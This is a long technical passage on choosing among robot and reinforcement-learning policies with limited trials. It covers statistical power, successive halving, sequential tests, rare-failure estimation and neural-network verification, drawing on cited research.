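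In *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025) compared 11 ways of predicting a language model's full score from a few questions, across 19 benchmarks. Taking a random sample and using regression to predict the missing answers did better than most of the methods that chose questions carefully. When the new models were stronger than those used to fit the methods, all of the methods got worse, and few beat the plain average of a random sample. The researchers' own method consistently beat that average, but its gains were modest.

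Small tests seem to carry over better to new questions than to new models. *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (2025) found that small subsets chosen from entire benchmarks could compare models almost as well on fresh questions of the same kind as on the original ones. *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (2026) chose subsets using older models and found that, on one language benchmark, newer models were harder to predict than randomly chosen ones under every selection method it used.

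This is the same problem as with the policy that came first on conditions A and D. To detect it, a team can occasionally run a few new candidates through the whole pool and compare their scores with those from the short test. Ndzomga recommends full runs when first setting up a test, from time to time to check for drift, and whenever capabilities change a lot. Adding a few randomly chosen conditions to each short test is a safeguard that takes fewer runs, but those conditions may miss a particular weakness.

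### Choosing the next trial from the results so far

A team can choose each test condition after seeing the previous results, instead of fixing them all in advance. In *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies*, Liao, Cui and colleagues (2026) tried this with a robot arm on three tasks, such as picking up a block. They varied the object's position, the table's height and the camera's viewpoint. For comparison, they first ran the robot in all 2,331 feasible combinations, which took about a minute each.

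They then simulated a tester with a budget of 100 trials on each task. The first 30 were random. After that, a statistical model predicted the robot's score in every untried combination and estimated the uncertainty of each prediction, and the tester ran the combination expected to be most informative. This usually matched the best accuracy of random testing with 20 to 40 fewer trials. Random testing still performed well, though, and a few of the methods for choosing informative trials didn't beat it.

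The method predicts where a single policy will fail, which is useful for deciding what training data to collect next. For comparing policies, Anwar, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Evaluation of Multi-Task Robot Policies With Active Experiment Selection*, choose both the policy and the task. They also count the work of rearranging the scene, and rank possible experiments by

expected information / (λ × cost of switching task + 1)

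where λ sets how much the cost matters. If λ times the switching cost is 1, an experiment on a new task has to be more than twice as informative as one on the current task.

Anwar and colleagues tested this on existing results, including 11 checkpoints of one policy on 50 simulated tasks. Their model estimates how similar tasks are from the wording of their instructions, so success at picking up an apple raises its prediction for picking up an orange. Choosing informative experiments often made it possible to estimate average performance with less effort than choosing experiments at random. It was only slightly better for predicting the full range of outcomes, and the advantage varied between datasets.

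Choosing difficult tasks can make a ranking worse. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of ranking agents while deciding which tasks to run. Nash averaging, which pits the agents against an opponent that picks tasks on which they score badly, produced some of the worst rankings because the opponent concentrated on unrepresentative tasks. RPOSST's antagonist instead looks for policies that the test scores wrongly, and the protagonist can respond only by making the test more accurate.

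Plain averages gave some of the best rankings on Lanctot and colleagues' artificial data but the worst full ranking on Atari games. This is partly because the study defined the correct Atari ranking as the one that agreed best with the agents' order in each game. An average also counts the size of each win, so an agent that wins a few games by a lot can rank above one that wins most games narrowly. A team that cares about average return should therefore be careful about adopting a method because it did well in the Atari comparison.

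Most of these methods also use trials on policies that are clearly not the best, because they are designed to evaluate or rank every policy. Anwar and colleagues note that finding only the policy with the best average would need a different way of choosing experiments.

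## Dividing a limited number of trials among the candidates

A team that will deploy only one policy doesn't need precise scores for weak candidates. Once it has chosen the test conditions, it can test every candidate briefly, drop the weak ones, and use most of its trials on those that might be the best. These remaining candidates need many trials because good policies are hard to tell apart.

### Telling 85% from 80%

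Suppose policy A truly succeeds 85% of the time and policy B 80%. The team wants a test that reports a difference only 5% of the time when there is none, and that detects this real difference 80% of the time. Statisticians describe this as 80% power at the 5% level. The number of trials needed for each policy is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the true success rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the points on the normal curve that correspond to 5% and 80%. The answer is about 900 trials per policy, or 1,800 in all. The gap is squared, so larger differences are much cheaper to detect. Telling 85% from 75% takes about 250 trials per policy, and telling 85% from 65% takes about 70.

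Robot researchers usually run far fewer trials. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, give 10 to 60 as typical. With 50 trials per policy, the test would detect the difference between success rates of 85% and 80% only about 10% of the time.

Choosing between two policies takes less evidence than proving that one is better. If the team takes the policy with the higher score, 50 trials per policy give it about a 75% chance of picking A, and 190 give it a 90% chance. When both policies are new and switching between them has no drawbacks, the team has no reason to demand proof. A team considering replacing a policy its customers already rely on has more to lose from a mistake.

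### Running both policies from the same starts

Some trials are easy for any policy and others are hard for all of them. If A happens to get more of the easy ones, it looks better than it is. Testers can remove this source of luck by running both policies from the same starting state with the same seed. Here is an invented set of results for such pairs, as shares of all pairs:

| | B succeeds | B fails |
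|---|---|---|
| A succeeds | 75% | 10% |
| A fails | 5% | 10% |

Policy A still succeeds 85% of the time and policy B 80%, but they get different results in only 15% of pairs, compared with 29% if their random starts were separate. For paired trials, the term in square brackets in the formula becomes the share of pairs that differ minus the squared difference in success rates, which is 0.1475 instead of 0.2875. The team then needs about 460 pairs, roughly half as many trials as before.

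McNemar's test, the usual test for paired successes and failures, uses only the pairs in which one policy succeeds and the other fails. If all *m* of those pairs favor the same policy, the chance of a result at least that lopsided between equal policies is 2 × (1/2)^*m*, which first falls below 5% when *m* is 6. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (Srinivasan and Menzies, 2026) points out that on 48 shared software tasks, no gap smaller than 6/48, or 12.5 percentage points, can therefore be significant. Each agent usually wins some tasks, so the gap needed for 80% power is larger, at 20.7 points in the paper's simulations.

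Pairing helps less when the two policies' runs soon diverge. Two drivers who start from the same grid position may be in different traffic by the second lap, and using the same seed doesn't give them equal luck for the rest of the race. Each pair of trials also needs a new starting state. Snyder and colleagues ran one of their robot comparisons from five starting arrangements, ten times each. Those 50 trials are good evidence about the five arrangements but weaker evidence about others.

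### Halving the field

With dozens of candidates, the task becomes what statisticians call *best-arm identification*. The name comes from slot machines, known as one-armed bandits, and here each arm is a policy. *Rethinking Successive Rejects Algorithms* (2026) defines the task as using noisy measurements to select the option with the largest mean. In the fixed-budget version, the tester decides after each result what to measure next and picks a winner when the trials run out.

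*Successive halving* is one of the simplest methods. It divides the budget into equal rounds, tests all the remaining candidates equally in each round, and drops the worse half. With 64 candidates and 1,920 trials, there are six rounds of 320:

| Round | Candidates | New trials each | Trials each so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 32 | 10 | 15 |
| 3 | 16 | 20 | 35 |
| 4 | 8 | 40 | 75 |
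| 5 | 4 | 80 | 155 |
| 6 | 2 | 160 | 315 |

Equal division would give every candidate 30 trials. Halving gives each of the two finalists 315, but it eliminates half the candidates after only five trials each.

Suppose one policy succeeds 90% of the time and the other 63 succeed 80% of the time. Halving drops the best policy in the first round about 27% of the time, usually because it failed once and lost a tie. Halving still chooses the best policy about half the time, compared with 19% for equal division. Equal division does worse because the best policy averages 27 successes in 30 trials, and there is a 94% chance that at least one of the others gets 28 or more.

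If several candidates are nearly as good as the best, dropping one of them early does little harm. Dropping a candidate early is riskiest when one policy is far better than the rest but five trials can make its failures look worse than they are. A team that suspects this can start with more trials per candidate, or first shorten the list using logged data or a simulator.

*Successive rejects* is more cautious at the start than halving. It drops one candidate at a time, so 64 candidates take 63 phases. On the same budget, the standard schedule gives every candidate 7 trials before it drops any. When half the candidates are gone, each remaining one has had about 14 trials, and the last two finish with about 219 each. The original version of halving ranks candidates only on the current round's results, whereas successive rejects uses running totals. Halving can use running totals too, which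 wastes less data. Halving is easier to organize on real robots because it needs only six decisions and the trials within a round can run in any order.

Both methods come with mathematical guarantees, but these are too loose to plan a test with. *An Algorithm for Fixed Budget Best Arm Identification with Combinatorial Exploration* (2025) quotes the bound for successive rejects with *K* candidates and *T* trials:

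chance of a wrong choice ≤ [*K*(*K* − 1)/2] × exp(−(*T* − *K*) / (*L* × *H*₂))

Here *L* grows roughly as the logarithm of *K*, and *H*₂ measures how hard the problem is. To compute *H*₂, divide each *k* by the squared gap between the best candidate and the *k*th best, and take the largest result. In the example, every other candidate is 0.1 behind the best, so *H*₂ is 64/0.01, or 6,400. With 1,920 trials, the right-hand side is above 1,800, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1. Lowering the bound to 5% would take more than 250,000 trials.

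The theory is more useful for comparing methods. *Tight (Lower) Bounds for the Fixed Budget Best Arm Identification Bandit Problem* (2016) proves that a method that isn't given a measure of the problem's difficulty needs about log *K* times as many trials as one that is. Successive rejects comes close to that limit. According to *Best Arm Identification with Fixed Budget* (2023), methods that eliminate candidates in phases also outperform the main alternatives in numerical experiments, though no single method can be optimal on every problem.

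### Spending trials where the choice is in doubt

Halving tests all the survivors equally within a round, even if one is nearly level with the leader and another is far behind. *Optimal computing budget allocation*, or OCBA, a method from the simulation of factories and other systems, adjusts the numbers continuously. It aims to maximize the probability of a correct choice. A candidate other than the leader gets trials in proportion to

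(standard deviation of its results / its gap to the leader)²

so a rival twice as close needs four times as many. The leader gets a large share as well, because every comparison involves it. For four policies and 1,000 trials, the formula gives:

| True success rate | Equal division | OCBA |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 250 | 390 |
| 85% | 250 | 447 |
| 80% | 250 | 140 |
| 60% | 250 | 23 |

The chance of a wrong choice falls from about 4.5% to about 2%.

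That calculation uses the true rates, which the team doesn't know. In practice, OCBA starts with a few trials of each candidate, then repeatedly estimates the means and variances and uses the formula to allocate another small batch of trials. Smaller batches mean more frequent recalculation and usually a better allocation, as *Convergence Rate Analysis for Optimal Computing Budget Allocation Algorithms* (2022) notes.

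Inaccurate early estimates can misdirect later trials. A good policy that fails in most of its first five trials seems far from the leader, so it gets few further trials to correct the estimate. A policy that succeeds in all five has an estimated variance of zero, so the formula would give it no more trials. *Analyzing and provably improving fixed budget ranking and selection algorithms* (2018) proposes a modification guaranteed to make the chance of error fall exponentially as the budget grows. A simpler precaution for success rates is to add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to every candidate's record.

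### Learning about one policy from another

Halving and OCBA treat the candidates as unrelated, so they have to run each one at least once, which takes at least 200 trials for 200 candidates. But many candidates resemble one another, especially neighboring checkpoints from the same training run, so a good result for one is evidence that similar ones are good too.

Konyushkova, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Active Offline Policy Selection*, use these similarities, along with estimates from logged data, to decide which policy to run next. Their model is a *Gaussian process*. It describes the team's uncertainty about each policy's true value with a normal distribution, and specifies how strongly the values of any two policies are correlated. The method works as follows:

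1. Take a sample of states from the logs and compute the action that every policy would choose in each. This needs no new trials.
2. For each pair of policies, average the distance *d* between their actions. The *kernel*, the function that sets the covariance of their values, is σ² exp(−*d*/*l*), where the length scale *l* controls how quickly the similarity fades.
3. Enter an off-policy estimate for each policy as one noisy observation of its value.
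4. Give each policy a score equal to its estimated value plus a multiple of its uncertainty, and run the policy with the highest score for one episode.
5. Update the estimates for all the policies and return to step 4. When the budget runs out, choose the policy with the highest estimated value.

Researchers call step 4 an *upper-confidence rule*. It can select a policy for a trial because its estimated performance is high, or because the estimate is so uncertain that the policy might be good. Testing an uncertain policy reduces that uncertainty, so the policy's score falls unless the results are good.

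Suppose policies A, B and C all have an estimated value of 50 points with a standard deviation of 10. A and B choose similar actions, and the kernel gives them a correlation of 0.8. C is different, with a correlation of only 0.1 with A. The return from a single episode has a standard deviation of 20. The team runs A once and it earns 80 points:

| Policy | Estimate | Standard deviation | Estimate + 2 standard deviations |
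|---|---|---|---|
| A | 56.0 | 8.9 | 73.9 |
| B | 54.8 | 9.3 | 73.5 |
| C | 50.6 | 10.0 | 70.6 |

The result of one episode is noisy, so A's estimate rises by only 6 of the 30 points. B's estimate rises by almost as much, although nobody has run B.

### Fifty to 200 candidates, and a real robot

Konyushkova and colleagues tested the method on nine simulated control tasks with 50 candidates each, and on four simulated robot-arm tasks and three Atari games with 200 each. They repeated every experiment 100 times with different random selections of candidates. Their method soon had lower regret than either choosing by the off-policy estimates alone or running the policies equally often. On the robot-arm tasks, its regret fell to less than half that of the off-policy choice within 100 episodes, too few to run each of the 200 candidates once.

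They also removed the parts of the method one at a time. Adding the off-policy estimates always helped considerably. The kernel improved results in 11 of 12 comparisons and made no difference in the other. The upper-confidence rule was generally better than equal testing, although without the other two parts it did badly at first. Raising the number of candidates from 25 to 200 hardly affected the full method, but made equal testing much worse on a budget of 100 episodes. The extra candidates were mostly variations on the same kinds of policy, so the method had little more to learn.

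The starting estimates came from fitted Q-evaluation. With less accurate estimators, some of which tended to rank the policies backward, the method still improved on the starting estimates within 50 episodes, but sometimes it would have performed better without them. A team should therefore check the estimates on policies of known quality before using them.

The kernel can also make policies that perform very differently look similar, because it averages differences in action over many states. Two racing policies that differ only in how late they brake for one corner will seem almost identical, even if one regularly crashes there.

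Each experiment on a real robot arm that stacks objects used 20 policies drawn from a set of 36. The off-policy estimates already ranked these policies very well. The active method reached even lower regret in fewer than 200 evaluations, though its results varied a lot. Each evaluation consisted of one attempt with each of five groups of objects.

They then looked for a better checkpoint of the best of the 36. The training run had 69, and testing them all would have taken too long. The Gaussian process predicted their values from the earlier results, and the researchers ran only the five most promising:

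| Training steps | Return | Gain over the existing best |
|---|---|---|
| 1,003,000 (existing best) | 24.59 | |
| 983,000 | 25.81 | 5.0% |
| 841,000 | 25.58 | 4.0% |
| 1,143,000 | 25.33 | 3.0% |
| 1,283,000 | 25.07 | 2.0% |
| 1,303,000 | 24.98 | 1.6% |

The 5.0% gain is the highest of five noisy results, so it is subject to the winner's curse. The average gain of 3.1% is a fairer estimate for these checkpoints, because the researchers picked all five before running any of them. The existing best was the top performer among 36 policies, so its score of 24.59 may be inflated too, in which case the true gains are larger. The top checkpoint comes from just 20,000 steps before the existing best in a run of more than a million steps, so some of the difference between the two may be noise.

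### Testing policies that are still learning

Some teams continue to train their candidates in the real environment, where any episode used to measure a policy could have been used to improve it. Merentitis, Vollgraf and colleagues (2019), in *A Bandit Framework for Optimal Selection of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, used bandit methods to decide which of several learning agents should act next. An upper-confidence rule found the best agent in all 200 runs on two simple tasks. Atari games were harder, partly because the top agents performed similarly and their scores varied a lot.

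*Active Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai, 2026) applies the idea to policies trained on logged data. Each turn gives one policy 4,000 steps of further training and 1,000 steps of testing. The method then fits a straight line to that policy's latest scores, forecasts its future score, and calculates the uncertainty of the forecast. The next turn goes to the policy that would have to exceed its forecast by the fewest units of uncertainty to beat the best score so far. Suppose that score is 80. A policy with a forecast of 70 and an uncertainty of 5 would have to exceed its forecast by two units. A policy with a forecast of 60 and an uncertainty of 15 would have to exceed its forecast by only about 1.3 units, so it gets the next turn.

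They tried this with 16 candidates per task and a million steps in all. On a scale where 0 is a policy that acts at random and 100 is the best result attainable with hindsight, the method's average final score was 82.3. Training one randomly chosen candidate gave 64.3, and dividing the steps equally gave 63.1. Deploying the best candidate without further training gave 28.6, so on these tasks the ranking before training was a poor guide to how well a policy could perform after it.

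The method did worst on two tasks, a swimming robot and a four-legged one, where policies often train for a long time before they improve. While scores are flat, a straight-line forecast predicts no improvement, so the method can use up its budget switching between policies. The winning score is also probably inflated because it is the highest of about 200 short tests.

### One set of trials for all the candidates

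When two policies would take the same action, a single trial can count for both. In *Explore Once, Evaluate Many*, Dragazis, Chen and Pacchiano (2026) use this to evaluate every candidate from one shared set of trials. They first record what each policy would do in a sample of situations, without acting. They use these records to calculate how often to run each policy so that the results inform the estimates for all of them. They then fit one model of the reward to all the results and use it to estimate every policy's value.

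The number of trials needed grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates. In the simplest bound, with a 5% chance of error, going from 20 candidates to 200 takes about 35% more trials, whereas testing each candidate separately would take ten times as many. The guarantee holds only for single decisions, such as which treatment to recommend, so it doesn't apply to a race or a robot task, which has thousands of linked decisions. It also requires the reward to be a weighted sum of known features. If the true relationship has another shape, the model's estimates can be wrong even when their stated uncertainty is small, as with the straight line fitted to drug doses in the work of Bastani and colleagues.

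### Accepting any agent close to the best

Finding the single best candidate takes many trials when several are nearly equal. Srinivasan and Menzies therefore set an easier target for teams choosing a software agent: find any affordable agent whose accuracy on the full benchmark is indistinguishable from that of the best affordable one. They took stored results from 34 agent runs on 48 SWE-bench tasks, which had cost about $5,400 to produce, and used them to simulate several ways of buying results one at a time.

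Successive halving met the target 80% of the time after spending $354, or 6.6% of the full cost. It was the cheapest method on six of seven benchmarks and tied for cheapest on the other. More elaborate methods rarely did better. These results assume that the team knows the cost of each attempt in advance. Without that knowledge, halving was cheapest on only four of the seven.

With a quarter of the full budget, halving picked the highest-scoring agent only 60.5% of the time, but its picks averaged 1.4 points below the best score. For most teams, the size of that gap matters more than how often halving finds the best agent.

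However, "indistinguishable" is a weak standard on a small benchmark. One agent that cost $34 to run on all 48 tasks scored 14.6 points below the $171 leader, yet the test couldn't distinguish them. On SciCode, it couldn't distinguish any pair, so every affordable choice counted as a success. Srinivasan and Menzies stress that an unresolved difference isn't evidence of equality. On SWE-bench, they could confirm that scores were within 10 points of each other for only 4.8% of agent pairs. A team would do better to decide how many points it is willing to lose, then check whether its data rule out a larger loss.

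### Stopping early

A team that has planned 900 trials per policy will want to stop if one of them is far ahead after 100. With an ordinary test, it can't check the results repeatedly and stop as soon as they are significant, because the 5% error rate applies to a single check after a number of trials fixed in advance. Each extra check is another chance for a random difference to look significant, and a team that stops there doesn't run the later trials that might have shrunk the difference. With five evenly spaced checks, the test finds a significant difference between two equal policies about 14% of the time, and with 20 checks about 25%. Snyder and colleagues confirmed the problem by applying Barnard's test, a standard way of comparing two success rates, after every trial and finding that its error rate exceeded the intended limit.

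Sequential tests set stricter thresholds so that the total chance of a false result stays within the limit however often the team looks. One of them works like a bet. The team starts with evidence *X* = 1 and updates it after each pair of trials:

*X* ← *X* × [1 + ξ × (result of A − result of B)]

With a stake ξ of 1/3, a pair that only A wins multiplies *X* by 1.33, a pair that only B wins multiplies it by 0.67, and a tie leaves it unchanged. The team declares A better if *X* ever reaches 20. When A is no better than B, the multiplier averages 1 or less, so Ville's inequality limits the chance that *X* will ever reach 20 to 1 in 20, or 5%.

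This is the core of N-SCORE, the method proposed in *Beyond Binary Success*. N-SCORE also adjusts the stake after each pair, using only earlier results. The argument still holds if A and B start from the same state. With the paired results in the earlier table and the best stake, the evidence reaches 20 after about 350 pairs on average, compared with about 690 with separate starts.

Snyder and colleagues designed STEP for trials that end in success or failure. The team testing the policies chooses the largest number of trials it could run and a limit on the chance of a false result. Before testing begins, a computer works out which counts of successes after each trial should make the team stop. The allowed chance of a false result rises evenly, so with a limit of 5% and a maximum of 500 trials per policy, each trial adds 0.01 percentage points.

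Two checkpoints of a robot's towel-folding policy had succeeded in 56% and 92% of 50 trials. Applied to these stored results, STEP would have stopped after 19 trials of each. Raising the planned maximum from 50 trials to 500 would have increased that only to 23, so a high maximum adds few trials. On three simulated tasks, STEP needed up to 32% fewer trials than earlier sequential methods.

No method of this kind can reliably detect a small difference in only a few trials. When two general-purpose robot policies succeeded in 68% and 76% of 100 trials each, STEP reached no decision. Snyder and colleagues estimate that the team would have needed to plan for about 500 trials per policy, which is also what the ordinary sample-size formula gives.

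Giving credit for partial success can reduce the number of trials needed by more than a better statistical test does. In one set of five simulated robot comparisons with a budget of 2,000 trials, STEP used 1,280 when it counted only complete successes, while N-SCORE used 598 when each completed subtask earned credit. But partial credit changes what counts as the best policy. It ranks a robot that always completes 80% of the steps above one that finishes the whole job half the time and otherwise does nothing, even though a customer who needs finished jobs would want the second robot.

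### Stopping early with many candidates

Testing every pair of candidates creates more chances for a false result. Twenty policies form 190 pairs, and the usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the allowed error rate by 190, so each comparison needs much stronger evidence. *AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) instead passes each settled pair's share of the allowed error to the pairs still in doubt, and directs new trials to those pairs. Ranking four policies from a public robot leaderboard this way took about half as many trials as with the Bonferroni correction.

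The saving was smaller in simulations with 20 policies and up to 500 trials of each. Both methods used a little over 9,000 trials, but *AnyRank* settled 182 of the 190 pairs and the Bonferroni correction settled 175. Good advance information helped only slightly. In one towel-folding comparison, a world model whose scores correlated at 0.89 with the real results reduced the number of robot trials from 204 to 195.

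On another set of seven leaderboard policies, 5,106 robot trials were not enough to separate the top five. The leaderboard's own statistical model still ranked all seven, and that ranking changed as more results were added.

To choose one policy out of 20, a team only has to compare the leader with the other 19, and doesn't need to rank those 19. If some policies are still too close to the leader to tell apart when the trials run out, the team can pick the one with the highest score, or choose among them based on something the trials didn't measure, such as running cost.

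## Finding rare failures that average scores miss

Two finalists with nearly equal average scores can differ greatly in how often they fail badly. Suppose a race without a crash earns 90 points on average, with a standard deviation of 10, and a race with a crash earns 0. Policy A crashes once in 1,000 races and policy B once in 100,000. The crashes lower A's average by only 0.09 points, but the average of 1,000 races has a standard error of about 0.3 points. To tell the policies apart by their scores with 80% power, the team would need about 200,000 races per policy.

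Counting crashes separately takes far fewer trials. In 3,000 races, A has a 95% chance of crashing at least once, while B has a 3% chance. But this only works for failures common enough to turn up in the trials, and a short test that reproduces the average score, like RPOSST's, doesn't make rare failures more likely to turn up.

### What a clean record proves

If a policy fails with probability *p* in each episode, the chance of *n* episodes without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which is close to e^(−*np*) when *p* is small. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible after a clean record, set that chance to 5%:

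e^(−*np*) = 0.05, so *p* = −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*

If a policy completes *n* test episodes without failing, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the *rule of three*. After 300 clean episodes, the bound is about 1 in 100. Lowering it to 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean episodes, or 104 days on one machine at five minutes each. A single failure in those 30,000 episodes raises the bound to about 4.74/*n*, or 1 in 6,300.

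In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) give the example of a self-driving car company for which one accident outweighs 100 million miles of faultless driving. By the rule of three, the company would need 300 million miles without an accident to be 95% confident that deploying the car was worthwhile.

The rule applies to one policy that the team chose in advance. Suppose 100 candidates all fail once in 10,000 episodes and each gets 30,000 trials. About five of them will finish without a failure by luck, and the team will naturally pick one of the five. For a bound that holds for all 100 candidates at once, the 5% chance of error has to cover all of them, which leaves 0.05% for each:

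e^(−*np*) = 0.05/100, so *p* = ln(2,000)/*n* ≈ 7.6/*n*

Bounding each candidate's failure rate at 1 in 10,000 then takes 76,000 episodes without a failure per candidate, or 7.6 million for all 100 candidates. Most teams can't run that many random tests, so researchers look for ways to make failures happen more often during testing.

### Learning from weaker policies

Policies fail much more often early in training, and Uesato and colleagues used those failures to predict where the finished policy would fail. Their method works like this:

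1. During training, record each episode's starting condition, how far training had progressed, how much exploratory noise the policy used, and whether it failed.
2. Train a second network to predict the probability of failure, *f*, from that information.
3. To find a failure quickly, draw thousands of starting conditions at random, run the finished policy only in the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeat until it fails.
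4. To estimate the failure rate, draw conditions from the deployment distribution but run each one only with probability √*f*. Then correct for having favored the risky ones.

The correction is the importance weighting that evaluators also use on logged data. If *c*ᵢ is 1 when episode *i* fails and 0 otherwise, the estimate is

*p̂* = (1/*n*) Σ *c*ᵢ × *Z*/√*f*(*x*ᵢ)

where *x*ᵢ is the starting condition and *Z* is the average of √*f* over a large random sample of conditions. Calculating *Z* is cheap because it takes only the predictor and no episodes. The square root gives the least noisy estimate when the predictions are right and the same starting condition sometimes leads to failure and sometimes doesn't.

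Here is an invented example in which one track in 1,000 is dangerous:

| | Dangerous tracks | Other tracks |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tracks in use | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| Predicted failure rate | 25% | 0.0001% |
| Share of guided test episodes | 33% | 67% |
| Weight of one failure | 0.003 | 1.5 |

Random testing would find a failure about once in 4,000 episodes, while guided testing would find one about once in 12. Of 1,200 guided episodes, about 400 would include a dangerous track and about 100 would end in failure. Weighting each failure by 0.003 gives an estimated failure rate of 100 × 0.003/1,200, or 0.00025, which matches the true rate of 1 in 4,000.

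Uesato and colleagues tested the method on a simulated car, which failed if it hit a wall, and on a simulated humanoid, which failed if it fell over. The first two rows of the table give the median for five policies on each task:

| Episodes needed | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| First failure, random testing | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| First failure, guided testing | 5 | 33 |
| Rate within a factor of three, random testing | 11,000 | 510,000 |
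| Rate within a factor of three, guided testing | 750 | 15,000 |

The estimates in the last two rows fell within a factor of three of the true rate 95% of the time. Training the humanoid took just under 300,000 episodes, and a team that ran the same number of random test episodes would still have had about a 7% chance of seeing no failure. Finding a failure took an average of 77 hours with random testing and 6 minutes with the predictor, which took another 70 minutes to train.

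Another way to find failures is to rerun the starting positions that caused them in training. On the humanoid, this was usually much faster than random testing, but it found no failures for one policy, because a policy can learn to handle the exact positions it practiced without learning to handle similar ones.

### Picking the most reliable of 50 policies

Uesato and colleagues then compared 50 checkpoints from a humanoid training run. After 500,000 episodes of random testing, 36 of the 50 had never failed, so the team would have had to choose among those 36 at random. With guided testing, they quickly found the weak checkpoints and picked one that failed less than a third as often as a random choice from the 36.

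To check these choices, the researchers ran 160,000 random episodes for each checkpoint, or 8 million in total, which took 231 days of processor time. Reliability rose and fell during training, and the last checkpoint wasn't a good choice. Two checkpoints never failed, so the researchers set their failure rate at 1 in 160,000. They called this conservative because they could have used zero, but by the rule of three the true rate could be as high as 1 in 53,000.

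### Failures the predictor misses

The method assumes that weaker policies fail in the same kinds of situation as the finished one. In the track example, suppose the finished policy developed a new behavior late in training that makes it crash on ordinary tracks once in 10,000 episodes, a hundred times as often as predicted. The true failure rate is then 0.00035. The 1,200 guided episodes have only about an 8% chance of including such a crash. If none occurs, the estimate stays near 0.00025, which is too low, but a single crash raises it to about 0.0015, more than four times the true rate.

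The estimate is still unbiased, but a single run of the test can be far off if the predictor has overlooked a type of failure. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) describes the same problem in language models, where a test that rarely samples some failures can give an extremely noisy estimate even if it finds many others.

Uesato and colleagues point out that a predictor trained on weak policies usually overestimates risk, so it is less likely to miss failures. Their humanoid predictor also gives higher risks to positions unlike any in its data. A team can also spend half its trials on random testing and use that result if it finds several failures, which at most doubles the number of trials needed.

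The 50 checkpoints came from the same kind of training, so their failures were probably more alike than those of candidates trained in different ways. A predictor that suits some candidates better than others would find failures in those candidates more easily. *Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation* (2025) therefore corrects its predictor during testing, using results from the agent being tested. This correction made the search for failures more efficient across several kinds of agent, although a poor initial predictor could still slow it down.

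If the riskiest conditions produce no failures, *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) recommends spreading tests evenly over the possible conditions. Failures tend to cluster, so the policy is more likely to fail in conditions far from all those it has already passed.

### Stress testing and splitting

Uesato and colleagues chose only the starting conditions, but a failure can also depend on what happens later in the episode. *Adaptive stress testing* trains a second agent to cause failures by choosing disturbances at every step, such as a gust of wind or an error in a sensor reading. According to *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026), the aim is to find the most probable failures. If probability were ignored, the agent could choose a series of huge sensor errors that would never occur in use. A well-known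 early application searched for the most likely ways aircraft could collide despite a prototype collision-avoidance system.

*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) applied this method to a commercial self-driving truck system, adding errors to the truck's perceived positions of other vehicles. It found failures where random testing had found none. A second method, which uses a diffusion model to generate failures, needed more computing but found more varied and more probable failures. Neither result shows how the methods would rank several candidates. Finding a likely path to a crash is very useful for fixing a policy, but it doesn't estimate how often the policy crashes.

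*Importance splitting* estimates the failure rate by dividing the path to a failure into levels, as described in *Sequential Monte Carlo for Network Resilience Assessment and Control* (2026). For a racing car, these levels might be coming within 2 meters of a wall, then 1 meter, then half a meter, then hitting it. The simulator saves its state whenever a run reaches a new level, and the next batch of runs starts from those saved states. The failure rate is the product of the probabilities of getting from each level to the next.

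If each of the four steps has a probability of one in ten, the crash rate is 1 in 10,000. With 1,000 runs per level, the estimate would have a typical error of about 19% if the runs were independent. Random testing would need about 280,000 full episodes for the same precision. Runs that start from the same saved state tend to have similar outcomes, so the actual reduction in testing is smaller.

Splitting needs a simulator that can restart from a saved state, and a measure of how close the policy is to failing. It's little use for failures that come without warning. *A Taxonomy of Distance Metrics for Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (2026) notes that the method's efficiency depends strongly on where the levels are set. *Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (2025) sets them during the test, based on how far the runs get. These recent papers study computer networks, timed systems and financial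 contracts, so they are weak evidence about how much simulation splitting would save on learned policies.

### Ruling out policies with a verifier

A *verifier* is a program that can check a whole range of inputs at once, whereas the methods described so far test a finite number of situations. It takes a network, a range of inputs and a forbidden output, and either finds an input in that range that produces the output or proves that there is none.

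Verification is possible because many networks consist of units called ReLUs, each of which outputs either its input or zero. Once the verifier fixes which of the two each unit outputs, the network is a linear formula that is easy to check. A network with 32 such units has up to 4.3 billion combinations, but a verifier can rule out large groups of them at once.

In *Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems*, Amir, Corsi and colleagues (2022) used a verifier to choose a policy for a small wheeled robot that has to reach a target without a map. The network's nine inputs were seven laser distance measurements and the direction and distance of the target. It had two layers of 16 units and three outputs, for moving forward, turning left and turning right. The researchers trained 780 policies with three algorithms, and every policy had succeeded in at least 96% of training episodes.

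They checked six properties for each policy. Three covered driving into an obstacle when the robot could have turned away from it, and the other three covered turning on the spot forever. Here is how many of the 260 policies from each algorithm could fail:

| Algorithm | Could drive into an obstacle | Could turn left and right forever |
|---|---|---|
| DDQN | 260 | 260 |
| Reinforce | 256 | 145 |
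| PPO | 236 | 214 |

Of the 780 policies, 778 violated at least one of the six properties. The other two were both trained with PPO. One needed at least twice as much distance from an obstacle as the other before it would move forward, so the team could prefer the less cautious policy, which would probably take shorter routes. The researchers confirmed on a real robot that some of the rejected policies failed as predicted.

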